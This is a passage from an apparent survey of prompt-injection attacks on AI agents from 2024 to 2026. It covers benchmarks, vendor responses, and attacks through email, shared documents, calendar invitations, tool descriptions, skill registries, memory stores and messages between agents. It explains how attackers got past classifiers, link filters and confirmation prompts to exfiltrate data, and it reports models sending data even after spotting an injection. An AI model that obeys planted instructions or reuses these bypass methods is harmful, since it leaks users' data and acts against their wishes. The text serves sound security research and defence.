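| The consequences | A smaller refund will trigger a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The options | The system can't process a smaller sum | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a figure | The $899.99 leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
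| The facts | The authorised refund is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The detector worked best on the attack that most resembles a command, the kind that earlier benchmarks mainly test. It worked less well on false facts, which looked more like ordinary evidence.

Restricting the agent's tools helped even less. Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against a policy, lowered the overall attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%. An inflated refund, for example, uses the same tool as a correct one, so restricting which tools the agent can use does not prevent it. In AgentDojo, by contrast, limiting the agent to the tools its task required had cut attack success to 7.5%, because the attack could be carried out with those tools in only 17% of cases.

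CaMeL, a stricter defence that tracks where each value came from, cut the attack success rate to 1.3%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from misinformation by whether the buyer has the authority to settle the user's question. If the user asks what refund the order record allows, the buyer has no right to decide the answer, and text that tries to do so is an attack. A false claim is misinformation if the user asks only for the buyer's side of the story. To make this distinction testable, every request or its surrounding instructions identify the source that settles the question. Real users may be less explicit, which could make the attacks more successful in practice. But every test also uses a task that reaches the disputed decision, which a real attacker can't guarantee.

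### Reading a score in 2026

Some recent models still do badly on AgentDojo's original channel, hostile text in tool results. Sakib and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 37.5% across their 13 models. Comparing that directly with the 2024 scores would be unreliable, because the researchers added a tool of their own and AgentDojo has grown. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes over 900 pairs of tasks, up from 629. On a newer set of web tasks, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* reports that planted text diverted GPT-5 from its task 13% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 43%.

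WASP has become less useful for comparing defences. According to *ceLLMate*, WASP's fixed attacks rarely reach the attacker's goal and do little to test defences as models improve. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes results from Agent Red Teaming, a largely private benchmark built from 1.8 million attempts in a public competition. Keeping the attacks private makes it harder for developers to train against them, but also prevents outsiders from checking most of what the attacker was allowed to do.

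Bad scores on the older tests are more informative than good ones. Anyone who can copy a published, fixed message can attack a model that obeys it. If a model ignores the message, that shows only that it resisted that wording in that channel, and its developer may have trained or filtered for that specific case. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found average success rates above 90% when attackers adapted the images and text on a web page instead of using a fixed message.

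## 2025 and 2026: shared documents, mail, calendars and web pages

Benchmarks place hostile text where an agent will read it, but a real attacker has to deliver that text. In 2025 security researchers showed how easy this had become. Companies were connecting assistants to their employees' mail, files and calendars. When an employee asks a question, such an assistant searches what the employee can open, copies relevant passages into the model's input, possibly including one from a stranger's email, and answers from them.

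Companies had generally assumed that an attacker needed an account, an employee to click on something, or control of a machine to steal internal documents. Greshake and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker who planted text would need none of these, but they tested mostly mock applications. The researchers in the following cases attacked products that people were using.

### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

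By mid-2024, more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make it leak a company's data. They called the flaw EchoLeak and disclosed it publicly that June.

The attacker in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) has no account at the company and can't query its Copilot, but can send an employee an email that passes the spam filter. The employee doesn't have to click on anything, but must later ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email, such as a request to summarise recent mail.

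The email told Copilot to put the most sensitive details it had retrieved into the web address of an image. The program that displayed Copilot's answer then fetched the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server. The attack could reach any mail or files that Copilot could retrieve for that employee.

Microsoft had three defences against this. A classifier looked for planted instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and browser rules blocked images from unapproved sites. The email got past the classifier because it was worded as a request to its human recipient. The filter missed one way of writing a link, and the browser rules approved a Microsoft service that could be made to fetch the attacker's address. EchoLeak required very little access but considerable skill, since the attacker had to find a gap in each defence. Copilot is a commercial product,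 so an attacker could presumably look for those gaps using their own subscription.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production system. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, instead describes it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak was a demonstration. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the flaw had a critical severity score of 9.3, but that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it.

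### A document uploaded to ChatGPT

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, the AI security company Zenity (2025) announced attacks on several companies' agents. One attack used Connectors, which lets ChatGPT search a user's accounts with services such as Google Drive and SharePoint.

The attacker in Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* writes a document containing instructions in tiny white text. The attacker needs no access to the victim's ChatGPT or Google account, but the document has to reach someone who will use it. In the demonstration, the victim uploaded the document and asked for a summary. ChatGPT instead searched the victim's Google Drive, found API keys (passwords that programs use to connect to services) and sent them out in the web address of an image, much as Copilot had.

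Reports differ on what the victim has to do. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reported that sharing the document with someone was enough, while in Zenity Labs' own post the victim uploads it. Anyone can share a file, but getting a particular person to upload it takes luck or a good pretext. Zenity Labs suggests that a malicious employee could improve the odds by adding hidden text to many of the company's documents. That attacker has an account and uses it to plant text that reaches colleagues' files the account can't open.

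### A calendar invitation to Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) wrote *Invitation Is All You Need!* to refute the belief that attacks on deployed AI systems need inside access, expensive hardware and expertise in machine learning. Their attacker knows the victim's email address and can send an email, calendar invitation or shared file. They tested Google's Gemini assistants on their own accounts.

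In most of their demonstrations, the title of an invitation contained the instructions. The victim asked Gemini about upcoming meetings and then replied with an ordinary word such as "thanks". The attack needed this reply because Google had stopped Gemini's calendar agent from directly starting another agent, such as the one that controls household devices. The instructions got around this by telling Gemini to wait for the victim's next message.

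The 14 scenarios included deleting appointments, stealing emails, finding out where the user was, streaming video of them over Zoom, switching on a boiler and opening the windows of their home.

Whether a stranger can add an event to a victim's calendar depends on the victim's settings. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once the user responds. Nassi and colleagues think most people keep the default, though they have no figures. They also point out that a spouse, a boss or a former friend may already be a known sender. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that the text has no effect until the assistant retrieves the event, which the attacker can't guarantee.

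Nassi and colleagues rated nearly all of these attacks "very likely". They scored six factors from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks: equipment (3), expertise (2), window of opportunity (3), knowledge of the target (2), preparation time (3) and what the user has to do (2). The average is

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

and "very likely" starts at 2.4. None of the factors measures how many people would want to attack or how often an attempt works, so the rating means that the attacks are easy to try. The same applies to the finding that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, which combines this rating with the harm each attack could do.

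A sequel, SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), showed that the attacker could be anyone able to make a message notification appear on the victim's phone, through WhatsApp, Slack or a text message. The attack works when the victim asks Gemini to read out the notifications, perhaps while driving. Since the earlier attack, Google had added a check that seemed to compare a sensitive action with Gemini's last question and the user's answer. The researcher got around it by making Gemini ask two questions at once, one of which the user could not understand or did not hear. When the user said "yes" to the harmless question, Gemini also treated the answer as permission to open a window.

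### A meeting request to a browser

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms for its user. In March 2026, Zenity (2026) disclosed that an attacker could hijack the agent with a calendar invitation. In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the invitation looked like one for a job interview, and the victim asked Comet to accept it. Comet followed the invitation's instructions to visit the attacker's website, then opened folders on the victim's computer, read a file of dummy passwords and sent the contents to the attacker. In one version Comet showed a warning after sending the data, and in another it showed none.

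The researchers had practised with two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and revised the invitation until it worked with many differently worded requests. A real attacker could rehearse in the same way and then send the target a single invitation. Liu, Han and colleagues' benchmark allows for such rehearsal. Zenity Labs adds that making so many attempts gives the vendor a chance to notice.

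Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that the company had attacked five browser agents by August 2026. In one case described in SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, a user asked Claude in Chrome to summarise their latest emails. A single hostile email among them let the attacker copy the inbox and gain access to every file in the user's Google Drive. In another, a comment on the social network X led ChatGPT Atlas to send phishing messages to the user's WhatsApp contacts.

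Demonstrations like these show that an attack is possible but not how often it works. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* notes that some attacks never reach the model, because Claude's actions don't lead it to the hostile text. The weakness also appears outside one company's tests. Priyadarshini (2026), in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, reports that researchers could trick four of the seven AI browsers they tested into handing over personal data.

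Some attacks still need a foothold on the victim's machine. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July 2026 attack on Claude's Chrome extension that works only if the victim has also installed a hostile extension.

### Why permissions did not help

A permission system decides whether an account may open a file. An assistant uses the victim's account, so the system allows its requests even when an attacker's text prompted them. An attacker who lacks permission to open a file can therefore reach it by writing something the assistant will read. For example, the system would block a stranger who tried to open a company's payroll folder. But if the payroll manager's assistant follows instructions in the stranger's email and opens the folder, the system treats the request as the manager's and grants it.

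Browsers have a comparable rule, the same-origin policy, which prevents a page on one website from reading data on another. Without it, any page a person visited could read their bank account while they were logged in. Zenity argues that this protection fails once an agent can read one site and act on another in the same session. The agent carries the information across, as a person could by copying and pasting, so the hostile page doesn't have to break the rule. As late as 2026, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* found that existing research on injection attacks mostly dealt with attacks on individual pages and that none of it explicitly studied violations of the policy.

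One response is to let an agent do less than its user is allowed to do. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry brief, uses the idea of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that lacks any one of the three is much harder to use for stealing data. An email agent could, for example, read only messages from trusted senders or send mail only to approved recipients, though either limit makes it less useful. Removing one of the three also does little against other harms, since Gemini could open a window without reading private data or sending anything to the attacker.

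### How the vendors responded

| Product | When researchers reported the attack | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 |
| Gemini, through invitations | February 2025 | By late June, Google had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection |
| ChatGPT Connectors | Made public in August 2025 | OpenAI already checked image addresses; Zenity Labs got around the check and mentions no later fix |
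| Gemini, through notifications | August 2025 | Google confirmed in November that an improved classifier stopped the attacks |
| Comet | October 2025 | Perplexity blocked its agent from opening local files; Zenity Labs confirmed the fix in February 2026 |
| Claude in Chrome | December 2025 and January 2026 | Anthropic classed the reports as "informative"; no patch by August 2026 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | January 2026 | OpenAI acknowledged the report; no patch by August 2026, when it was about to close the browser |

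Perplexity's block is the easiest of these fixes to evaluate because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The agent can't open local files, whatever it has read. Zenity Labs still found a way around the first version within four days. Notebookcheck says Zenity Labs bypassed the fix twice, but Zenity Labs' own timeline lists only one bypass.

Google relied more on detecting hostile text and asking users to confirm actions. The notification attack showed that confirmation protects users only to the extent that they understand what they are being asked. Notebookcheck likewise reports that the attack on Claude worked in the mode that asks for permission before acting. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone.

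None of the vendors stopped its assistant from reading what strangers write, since that is much of what people use it for. In *PleaseFix*, Zenity co-founder Bargury (2026) criticizes the weaknesses of browser agents as "design choices, not vulnerabilities". Some vendors made nearly the same point when they declined to issue a patch, saying that the agents were working as intended.

### Research agents and the open web

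An attacker who sends an email or invitation has to choose a victim and find an address, but one who targets a research agent may only need to publish a web page. Such an agent takes an open question, runs tens or hundreds of searches and writes a long report with citations. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) say the most common assumption is that the attacker can publish pages but doesn't know the user's question and can't control search rankings. The attacker usually doesn't know which model the agent uses either.

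A somewhat stronger attacker edits a page that search engines already rank highly, such as a forum thread. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier attack, WARP, that changed only about 13 words on one such page. Agents retrieved the page in 57% to 76% of their research runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of their reports. A citation puts the attacker's words among the report's evidence, though it doesn't prove that the page changed the conclusion.

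Luo and colleagues tested how an attack they call agenda seeding affects a research agent's conclusions. The attacker invents a measure of quality on which their own product does well, without giving the agent any instructions. A research agent decides what to look for next partly from what it has already read, so it may compare every product by the invented measure. In 3,520 runs, the attack made the attacker's product the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports. Planted commands and pages optimised for AI search had almost no effect on the same budget.

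Defences against planted commands did not help, because the attack contained none. Tying the agent's searches to the user's original question did not help either. Telling the agent to verify what it read made the attack less successful but also made the reports less useful. Tagging information with its source kept the reports useful, but an attacker could get past it by spreading the bait over several websites. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues' detector similarly struggled with false facts in refund disputes.

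The experiment ran offline, so it can't show how often a live search engine would return the attacker's pages. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed had tested such an attack from start to finish on a commercial research product.

*Voluntary Servitude* (2026) comes closer to real conditions, although it tested browser agents on a simpler task. The researchers put a poisoned review page on a website of their own and asked four commercial agents to read it and recommend something. They tested two kinds of planted text on each agent, 20 times each: a plain instruction and one that exploited the agents' attention to safety warnings. The table shows how often the agents chose the attacker's listing.

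| Agent | Plain instruction | Safety warning |
|---|---|---|
| Brave's assistant | 100% | 100% |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 20% | 100% |
| Perplexity's Comet | 0% | 60% |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 0% | 20% |

Comet and Codex would have looked safe in a test that used only the plain instruction. Brave's result is notable because the company had studied such attacks on rival browsers. Its *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* called the attacks a systemic challenge for all AI-powered browsers.

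The agents in this test went straight to the poisoned page. In a separate test, an agent had to search for its sources, and it chose the attacker's listing in 49% to 66% of the queries that returned a poisoned page. A more selective search would return poisoned pages less often, but it would not change how the agent reacts to them.

### The email assistant, revisited

These cases change most rows of the earlier table for the hypothetical email assistant and add two channels, calendar invitations and message notifications.

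| Channel | Changed? | What researchers demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No | – |
| User message | Yes | A file the user uploads can contain an outsider's instructions, and a user's "yes" can approve something they never agreed to |
| Inbox | Yes | One email can expose internal files without a click |
| Calendar invitations | New | A title can be enough, if the user's settings let the invitation in |
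| Message notifications | New | Anyone who can message the phone can try |
| Shared files | Yes | A shared document can carry instructions to the assistant |
| Tool descriptions | No | – |
| Tool results | Yes | A published page can change a recommendation without giving any command |
| Memory | Yes | A notification led Gemini to save a false name for its user |
| Messages from other agents | Yes | A hijacked Atlas got Amazon's shopping assistant to place an order |

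Researchers already labelled the inbox, shared files and tool results untrusted, and the cases in those rows confirm the label and show what an outsider can reach. But they usually labelled the user message "trusted", with a caveat about pasted text. In the notification attack the user pasted nothing and said "yes" themselves, so checking that the message came from the user would not have stopped it. The assistant would also have had to establish what the user thought they were agreeing to.

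## 2025 and 2026: tools, extensions and stored memory

In nearly all of those cases, the attacker wrote messages, files or web pages, and the assistant's own tools worked as intended. InjecAgent and AgentDojo also assumed that the tools and their descriptions could be trusted, which was reasonable while developers wrote an agent's tools themselves or chose them from a short list.

MCP, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, made it easy to connect an agent to tools written by strangers. Anyone can publish an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. When a user adds a server, the agent's software copies the server's tool descriptions into the model's input, so the publisher's text reaches the model before the user has asked for anything. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of servers existed less than a year after MCP's release.

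### Instructions in a tool's description

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) demonstrated an attack it called tool poisoning. The researchers connected the programming assistant Cursor to a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions, and Cursor followed them. It read a file of the user's credentials and a private login key, then passed both to the tool as if they were part of the sum. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog box did not show the key.

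In a second experiment, Cursor had a trusted email tool and the attacker's tool for adding numbers. The attacker had written in the second tool's description that all email had to go to a certain address. Cursor then sent the user's email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The attacker's tool never had to run, so a user who checked which tools the agent had used would have seen only the trusted one.

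Some programs ask users to approve a tool when they install it, but the tool's server can send a different description later. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull". Software can detect the change by storing a hash of the approved description and comparing it with the hash of each new one, but this doesn't help if the description was hostile from the start.

An attacker may also gain by waiting until the agent trusts a tool. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), attacks through a tool the agent already trusted succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 82.8% for a newly introduced tool.

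### Are more capable models easier to poison?

Wang and colleagues built the first large test of tool poisoning from 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools. Each of its 1,348 cases adds one poisoned tool and gives the model a harmless request. The attack succeeds if the model calls a legitimate tool in the way the attacker wants. The test records the call without carrying it out, so it measures whether the model obeys the attacker but not whether any data escapes.

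The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed a detail of an action the user had requested, such as an email's recipient, succeeded more often (46.7%) than attacks that triggered a separate action (26.7% to 36.7%). Even the model that refused most often, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused in less than 3% of cases.

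Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often more vulnerable because they followed instructions better. Their main evidence came from Qwen3, a family of open models whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on or off.

| Qwen3 model | Attack success, reasoning off | Attack success, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
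| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning made every model much more vulnerable. The evidence on size is weaker because the 14-billion-parameter model was the hardest to poison, and the largest model was harder to poison than the 32-billion-parameter one.

The conclusion doesn't generally hold for the models of late 2026. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models with 45 attacks in July 2026, and this time the tools ran. The table shows some of the results.

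| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models were far more resistant than its older ones, while Mistral's newer model was twice as vulnerable as its predecessor. The developer seems to matter more than the model's general ability. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about hostile text in tool results. In its public contest, with 272,000 attempts on 13 models, more capable models were slightly less vulnerable, but the correlation (−0.31) was not statistically significant.

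The low scores don't all have the same explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. DeepSeek-R1's 3.6% is harder to interpret, because attacks in MCPTox succeeded 70.9% of the time against a model of that name. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well the models did ordinary tasks, so a model could have scored well by using tools badly. They also used published attacks, which newer models may have seen in training. Even the resistant models sometimes recognised a prompt injection and sent the data anyway, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in four of its ten failures.

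In May 2026, *When the Manual Lies* again reported the older finding that the most capable models were often the most vulnerable, but the leading models it tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. In November 2026, *Weighing the Envelope* repeated MCPTox's result without mentioning that newer models differ.

Some attacks depend less on wording, so a more careful model may not help. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested tools that websites offer to visiting agents. Of the five attacks that relied on a tool's description, three succeeded 13 to 18 percentage points less often on newer models, and the other two did not change. Two attacks on the protocol itself still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time.

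### Who is supposed to check the tool?

The software between the model and its tools could also stop poisoned descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their attacks through 11 agent frameworks and one direct connection to a model, and found no intentional defences. In nine of the 12 setups, the attacks' average success rate was between 23.4% and 26.1%. Attacks succeeded less often in two others, but only by accident. One rejected any new tool with the same name as an existing one, which blocked 14 of the 45 attacks, and the other rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed.

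The researchers then wrote a simple scanner for suspicious descriptions. It caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions. Many of the attacks it missed read like company policy, used another language or put the hostile text somewhere other than the description.

They also sent five reports to four organisations, all of which rejected them:

- The maintainers of the MCP software kit said that the program running the agent should review tool calls.
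- The makers of LangChain, the most widely used of the frameworks, said their library should pass on a server's information exactly as it arrived.
- Microsoft replied that the attacker "must already control the MCP server" and that its AutoGen framework "explicitly documents MCP servers as trusted".
- deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet servers themselves, but promised to make this clearer in its documentation.

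Microsoft's reply uses a threat model that excludes the tool's publisher as an attacker. This is partly reasonable, since people who install ordinary software also trust whoever made it. But a remote service that adds numbers would normally have no access to its user's email. An MCP description can give it that access through the agent, and users may not realise they are trusting the publisher with so much.

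### An attacker who only publishes a tool

Invariant Labs' attacker needed the user to connect to a hostile server. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, asked whether an attacker could also get an agent to choose their tool over its competitors. Their attack, ToolHijacker, is for agents with too many tools to show the model at once. Such an agent first retrieves the few tools whose descriptions best match the request, and the model then picks one. The attacker's tool has to pass both steps:

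P(chosen) = P(retrieved) × P(picked, once retrieved).

The attacker writes one part of the description for each step. Shi and colleagues call this setting "no-box" because the attacker can't send queries to the agent. The attacker also doesn't know the agent's model, its other tools or the user's exact words, so they tune the description on a stand-in agent with invented requests and invented competing tools.

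With Llama 3.3 as the attacker's stand-in for the target model, GPT-4o picked the attacker's tool 96.43% of the time on one set of tasks. The tool passed the retrieval step every time, so the attack failed only when GPT-4o didn't choose it. The attack succeeded 99.71% of the time against StruQ, a defence that trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. A filter for unnatural text missed 85.71% of the hostile tool descriptions.

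Shi and colleagues justify their assumption about the attacker by noting that open platforms let people publish tools and provide templates for describing them. They also cite earlier papers that make the same assumption. In their experiments, however, they put the hostile tool directly into the agent's collection. Publishing the tool would be enough if the agent searched a whole public registry, but if the owner installs a few tools by hand, the attacker first has to persuade the owner to install it.

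### Malicious skills in public registries

Real attackers have tried that with skills for OpenClaw, mostly on ClawHub, the public registry where users find them. The first reports came within days of each other. Tom's Hardware reported a count by the group OpenSourceMalware in *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub*. SC Media reported that the firm Koi Security then checked every skill on ClawHub with help from a researcher's own OpenClaw assistant. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, cites a higher estimate by Bitdefender. Two later studies, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) and *MalSkills* (2026), scanned far more skills.

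| Count | Published | Skills checked | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSourceMalware | About the start of February 2026 | Not stated | At least 14, uploaded in three days |
| Koi Security | Early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) |
| Bitdefender | Early February 2026 | Not stated | About 17% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | February 2026 | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | March 2026 | 150,108 in seven registries | 400 (0.27%) |

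The percentages differ so much partly because one campaign was behind most of the malicious skills on ClawHub when Koi Security examined it. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, quotes the firm as linking 335 of the 341 skills to that campaign. Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, a report by another security company, dates the discovery to 1 February. The later studies covered many more skills and counted only those they could confirm. All the figures measure what attackers published, not how many people installed it.

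Registries' own checks miss some of these skills. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported ones in three registries that said they scanned for malware or made other security checks.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. The researchers describe most of the sample as familiar supply-chain malware adapted to skills. According to Unit 42, however, a malicious skill can also act through accounts the agent is already logged in to.

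*MalTool* (2026) notes that earlier research mainly studied how a tool's name and description get people to install it and agents to select it, and that hardly anyone had studied malicious code inside the tool. Even a model that ignores every poisoned description can't protect users who install malware disguised as a prerequisite themselves.

### Writing to memory, with less and less access

A malicious skill stays on the computer until someone removes it. An attacker's text can last as long in an agent's memory, without anyone installing anything. The first studies of these memory attacks assumed an attacker with a lot of access.

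*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks agents that store past requests with their solutions and consult the most similar ones before acting. Software called an embedder turns each request into a list of numbers, and the agent retrieves the entries whose numbers are closest to those of the new request. *AgentPoison* assumes that the attacker can add entries to the store, read the embedder's weights, and put a trigger phrase in the user's request. The attacker searches for a phrase that gives any request containing it numbers close to those of the attacker's entries and far from those of all other entries.

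With less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned, the agents retrieved a hostile entry 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. The trigger also worked on embedders other than the one used to develop it, so the attacker may not need the target's weights.

Chen and colleagues defend the assumption that an attacker can write to the store by noting that an outside company may host it, or that the agent may use an unverified source such as Wikipedia. The Wikipedia example is convincing for a store of reference material, but outsiders can't normally edit an agent's record of its own work. The attacker also needs a way to get the trigger into someone else's request.

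*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removed both requirements. In its attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions and read the answers. One target was an agent that looks up medical records. The attacker asks about one patient and adds a false note that the patient's data is now under another patient's number. The agent repeats this in its reasoning and saves the exchange. The attacker shortens the note over several questions, until the saved question looks normal but the saved reasoning still contains the switch. When someone else later asks about the first patient, the agent follows the saved example and looks up the wrong person.

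MINJA got its records into memory 98.2% of the time and produced the intended reasoning 76.8% of the time across a shopping agent, a medical records agent and a general question-answering agent.

The attack works because the users share one memory. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would poison only the answers they receive themselves. Dong and colleagues say that sharing is common because agents perform better with examples from many people. They also cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, but that setting lets OpenAI use conversations for training, which is different from one user's assistant retrieving another user's records. They suggest that an attacker could hijack an account where memories are separate, but that requires more than ordinary access.

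By 2026 researchers were also studying an outsider who plants text in something the victim's agent reads. This attacker doesn't need shared memory, because the agent writes the text into the victim's own memory store. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker control of a single tool result.

| | AgentPoison (2024) | MINJA (2025) | MemoryDojo (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
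| How the attacker writes to memory | Directly | By asking the agent questions | Through one tool result |
| What the attacker knows | The embedder's weights | The agent's replies | In the stronger version, how the memory system works |
| What the victim's request must contain | A trigger phrase | A chosen term, such as a patient's number | No set phrase |
| Shared memory needed | No | Yes | No |

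Assumptions about normal attacker access have changed accordingly. *MemForm* (2026) labels direct control of the stored text a "stronger access setting". But *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) observed in July that research on defences still focused on attacks like AgentPoison and MINJA.

### What else is in the memory

MINJA needs little access, but its success depends on how much legitimate material the memory already contains. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeats the attack on a medical-records agent, first with an empty memory and then with six legitimate entries, two of them about the same patient. Attack success fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to 0% with a small Llama model. Doubling the number of poisoned questions from two to four made little difference.

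The test covered one pair of patients, one question and two fairly weak models, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But other work supports the same conclusion. *MEMSAD* (2026) found that in a store of 1,000 entries, legitimate entries crowded out MINJA's records, while AgentPoison's trigger still retrieved its entries every time. *MemPoison* (2026) found that both attacks were less effective on memory systems that select and rewrite what they save, because the rewriting can break the link between a request and the poisoned entry.

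More legitimate entries in an agent's memory therefore give some protection, because the agent retrieves only a few entries at a time and the hostile one has to be among them. Adding legitimate data did not give this protection in Souly and colleagues' experiments on training data, since a model learns from every document in its training set.

Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. They planted text once, then gave the agent ordinary tasks in new sessions. They also had another model refine the text for each memory system. The table shows the share of runs in which the planted text changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later task. The last column covers runs in which the memory already held about 50 conversations and the tasks came from several kinds of work.

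| Memory system | Basic text | Refined text | Memory already in use, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% | 45.2% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% | 21.8% |

A run counts even if only one of its many later tasks went wrong, and in the last column the attack affected at most 5.3% of individual tasks. That is still a large effect for one planted message, since the attacker does nothing more after the first session. Testing with an empty memory can also be misleading. Letta was the third most vulnerable system to the refined text, yet the attack never worked once its memory was in use.

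Companies have tried to poison AI assistants' memories outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses were putting hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. A click opens the user's assistant with a message already filled in, which tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such messages from 31 companies in 14 industries. These attackers were marketing departments with freely available tools, and their text reached the assistant as the user's own message. The count covers attempts, so it doesn't show how many assistants saved the instruction.

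## 2024 to 2026: messages between agents

Messages can carry a stranger's text from one agent to another, just as memory can carry it from one session to the next. Many systems now divide a task among several agents. One might read web pages, another search a database and a third write and run code, while an agent called the orchestrator selects which of them acts next. Designers have tended to treat all the agents as part of the system, and so to assume that messages between them are safe.

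That assumption can fail in two ways. An attacker can use outside content to take over one agent, which then passes on the attacker's instruction, or someone can alter a message between two honest agents. How plausible each is depends on where the agents run.

| Deployment | Outside content takes over an agent | Someone alters messages in transit |
|---|---|---|
| All agents in one program | Plausible if any agent reads mail, web pages or downloaded files | The attacker would already have to control the program or the computer |
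| One company's agents on several servers | Equally plausible | Needs a break-in or an unprotected connection |
| Agents with different owners | Plausible, and the other agent may itself be hostile | Possible for whoever runs a relay, but running a hostile agent is easier |

### An instruction that copies itself

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested whether planted text could reach agents that never read outside content. The attacker puts the text in an email, PDF or web page. The text tells the first agent to drop its task, do something for the attacker and repeat the whole text in its output, so that the next agent receives it too. It can also instruct agents to collect data as it passes between them.

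The test system was a chain of agents in which the first read the document and the others, such as a summariser and an editor, refined the result. Each agent saw the full message history in one version and only part of it in the other. For scams, malware links and manipulated content, an attack succeeded if the last agent gave the user the attacker's message without revealing the planted text. Data theft needed at least three hijacked agents: one to read the document, one to fetch the data and one to write the code that sent it out.

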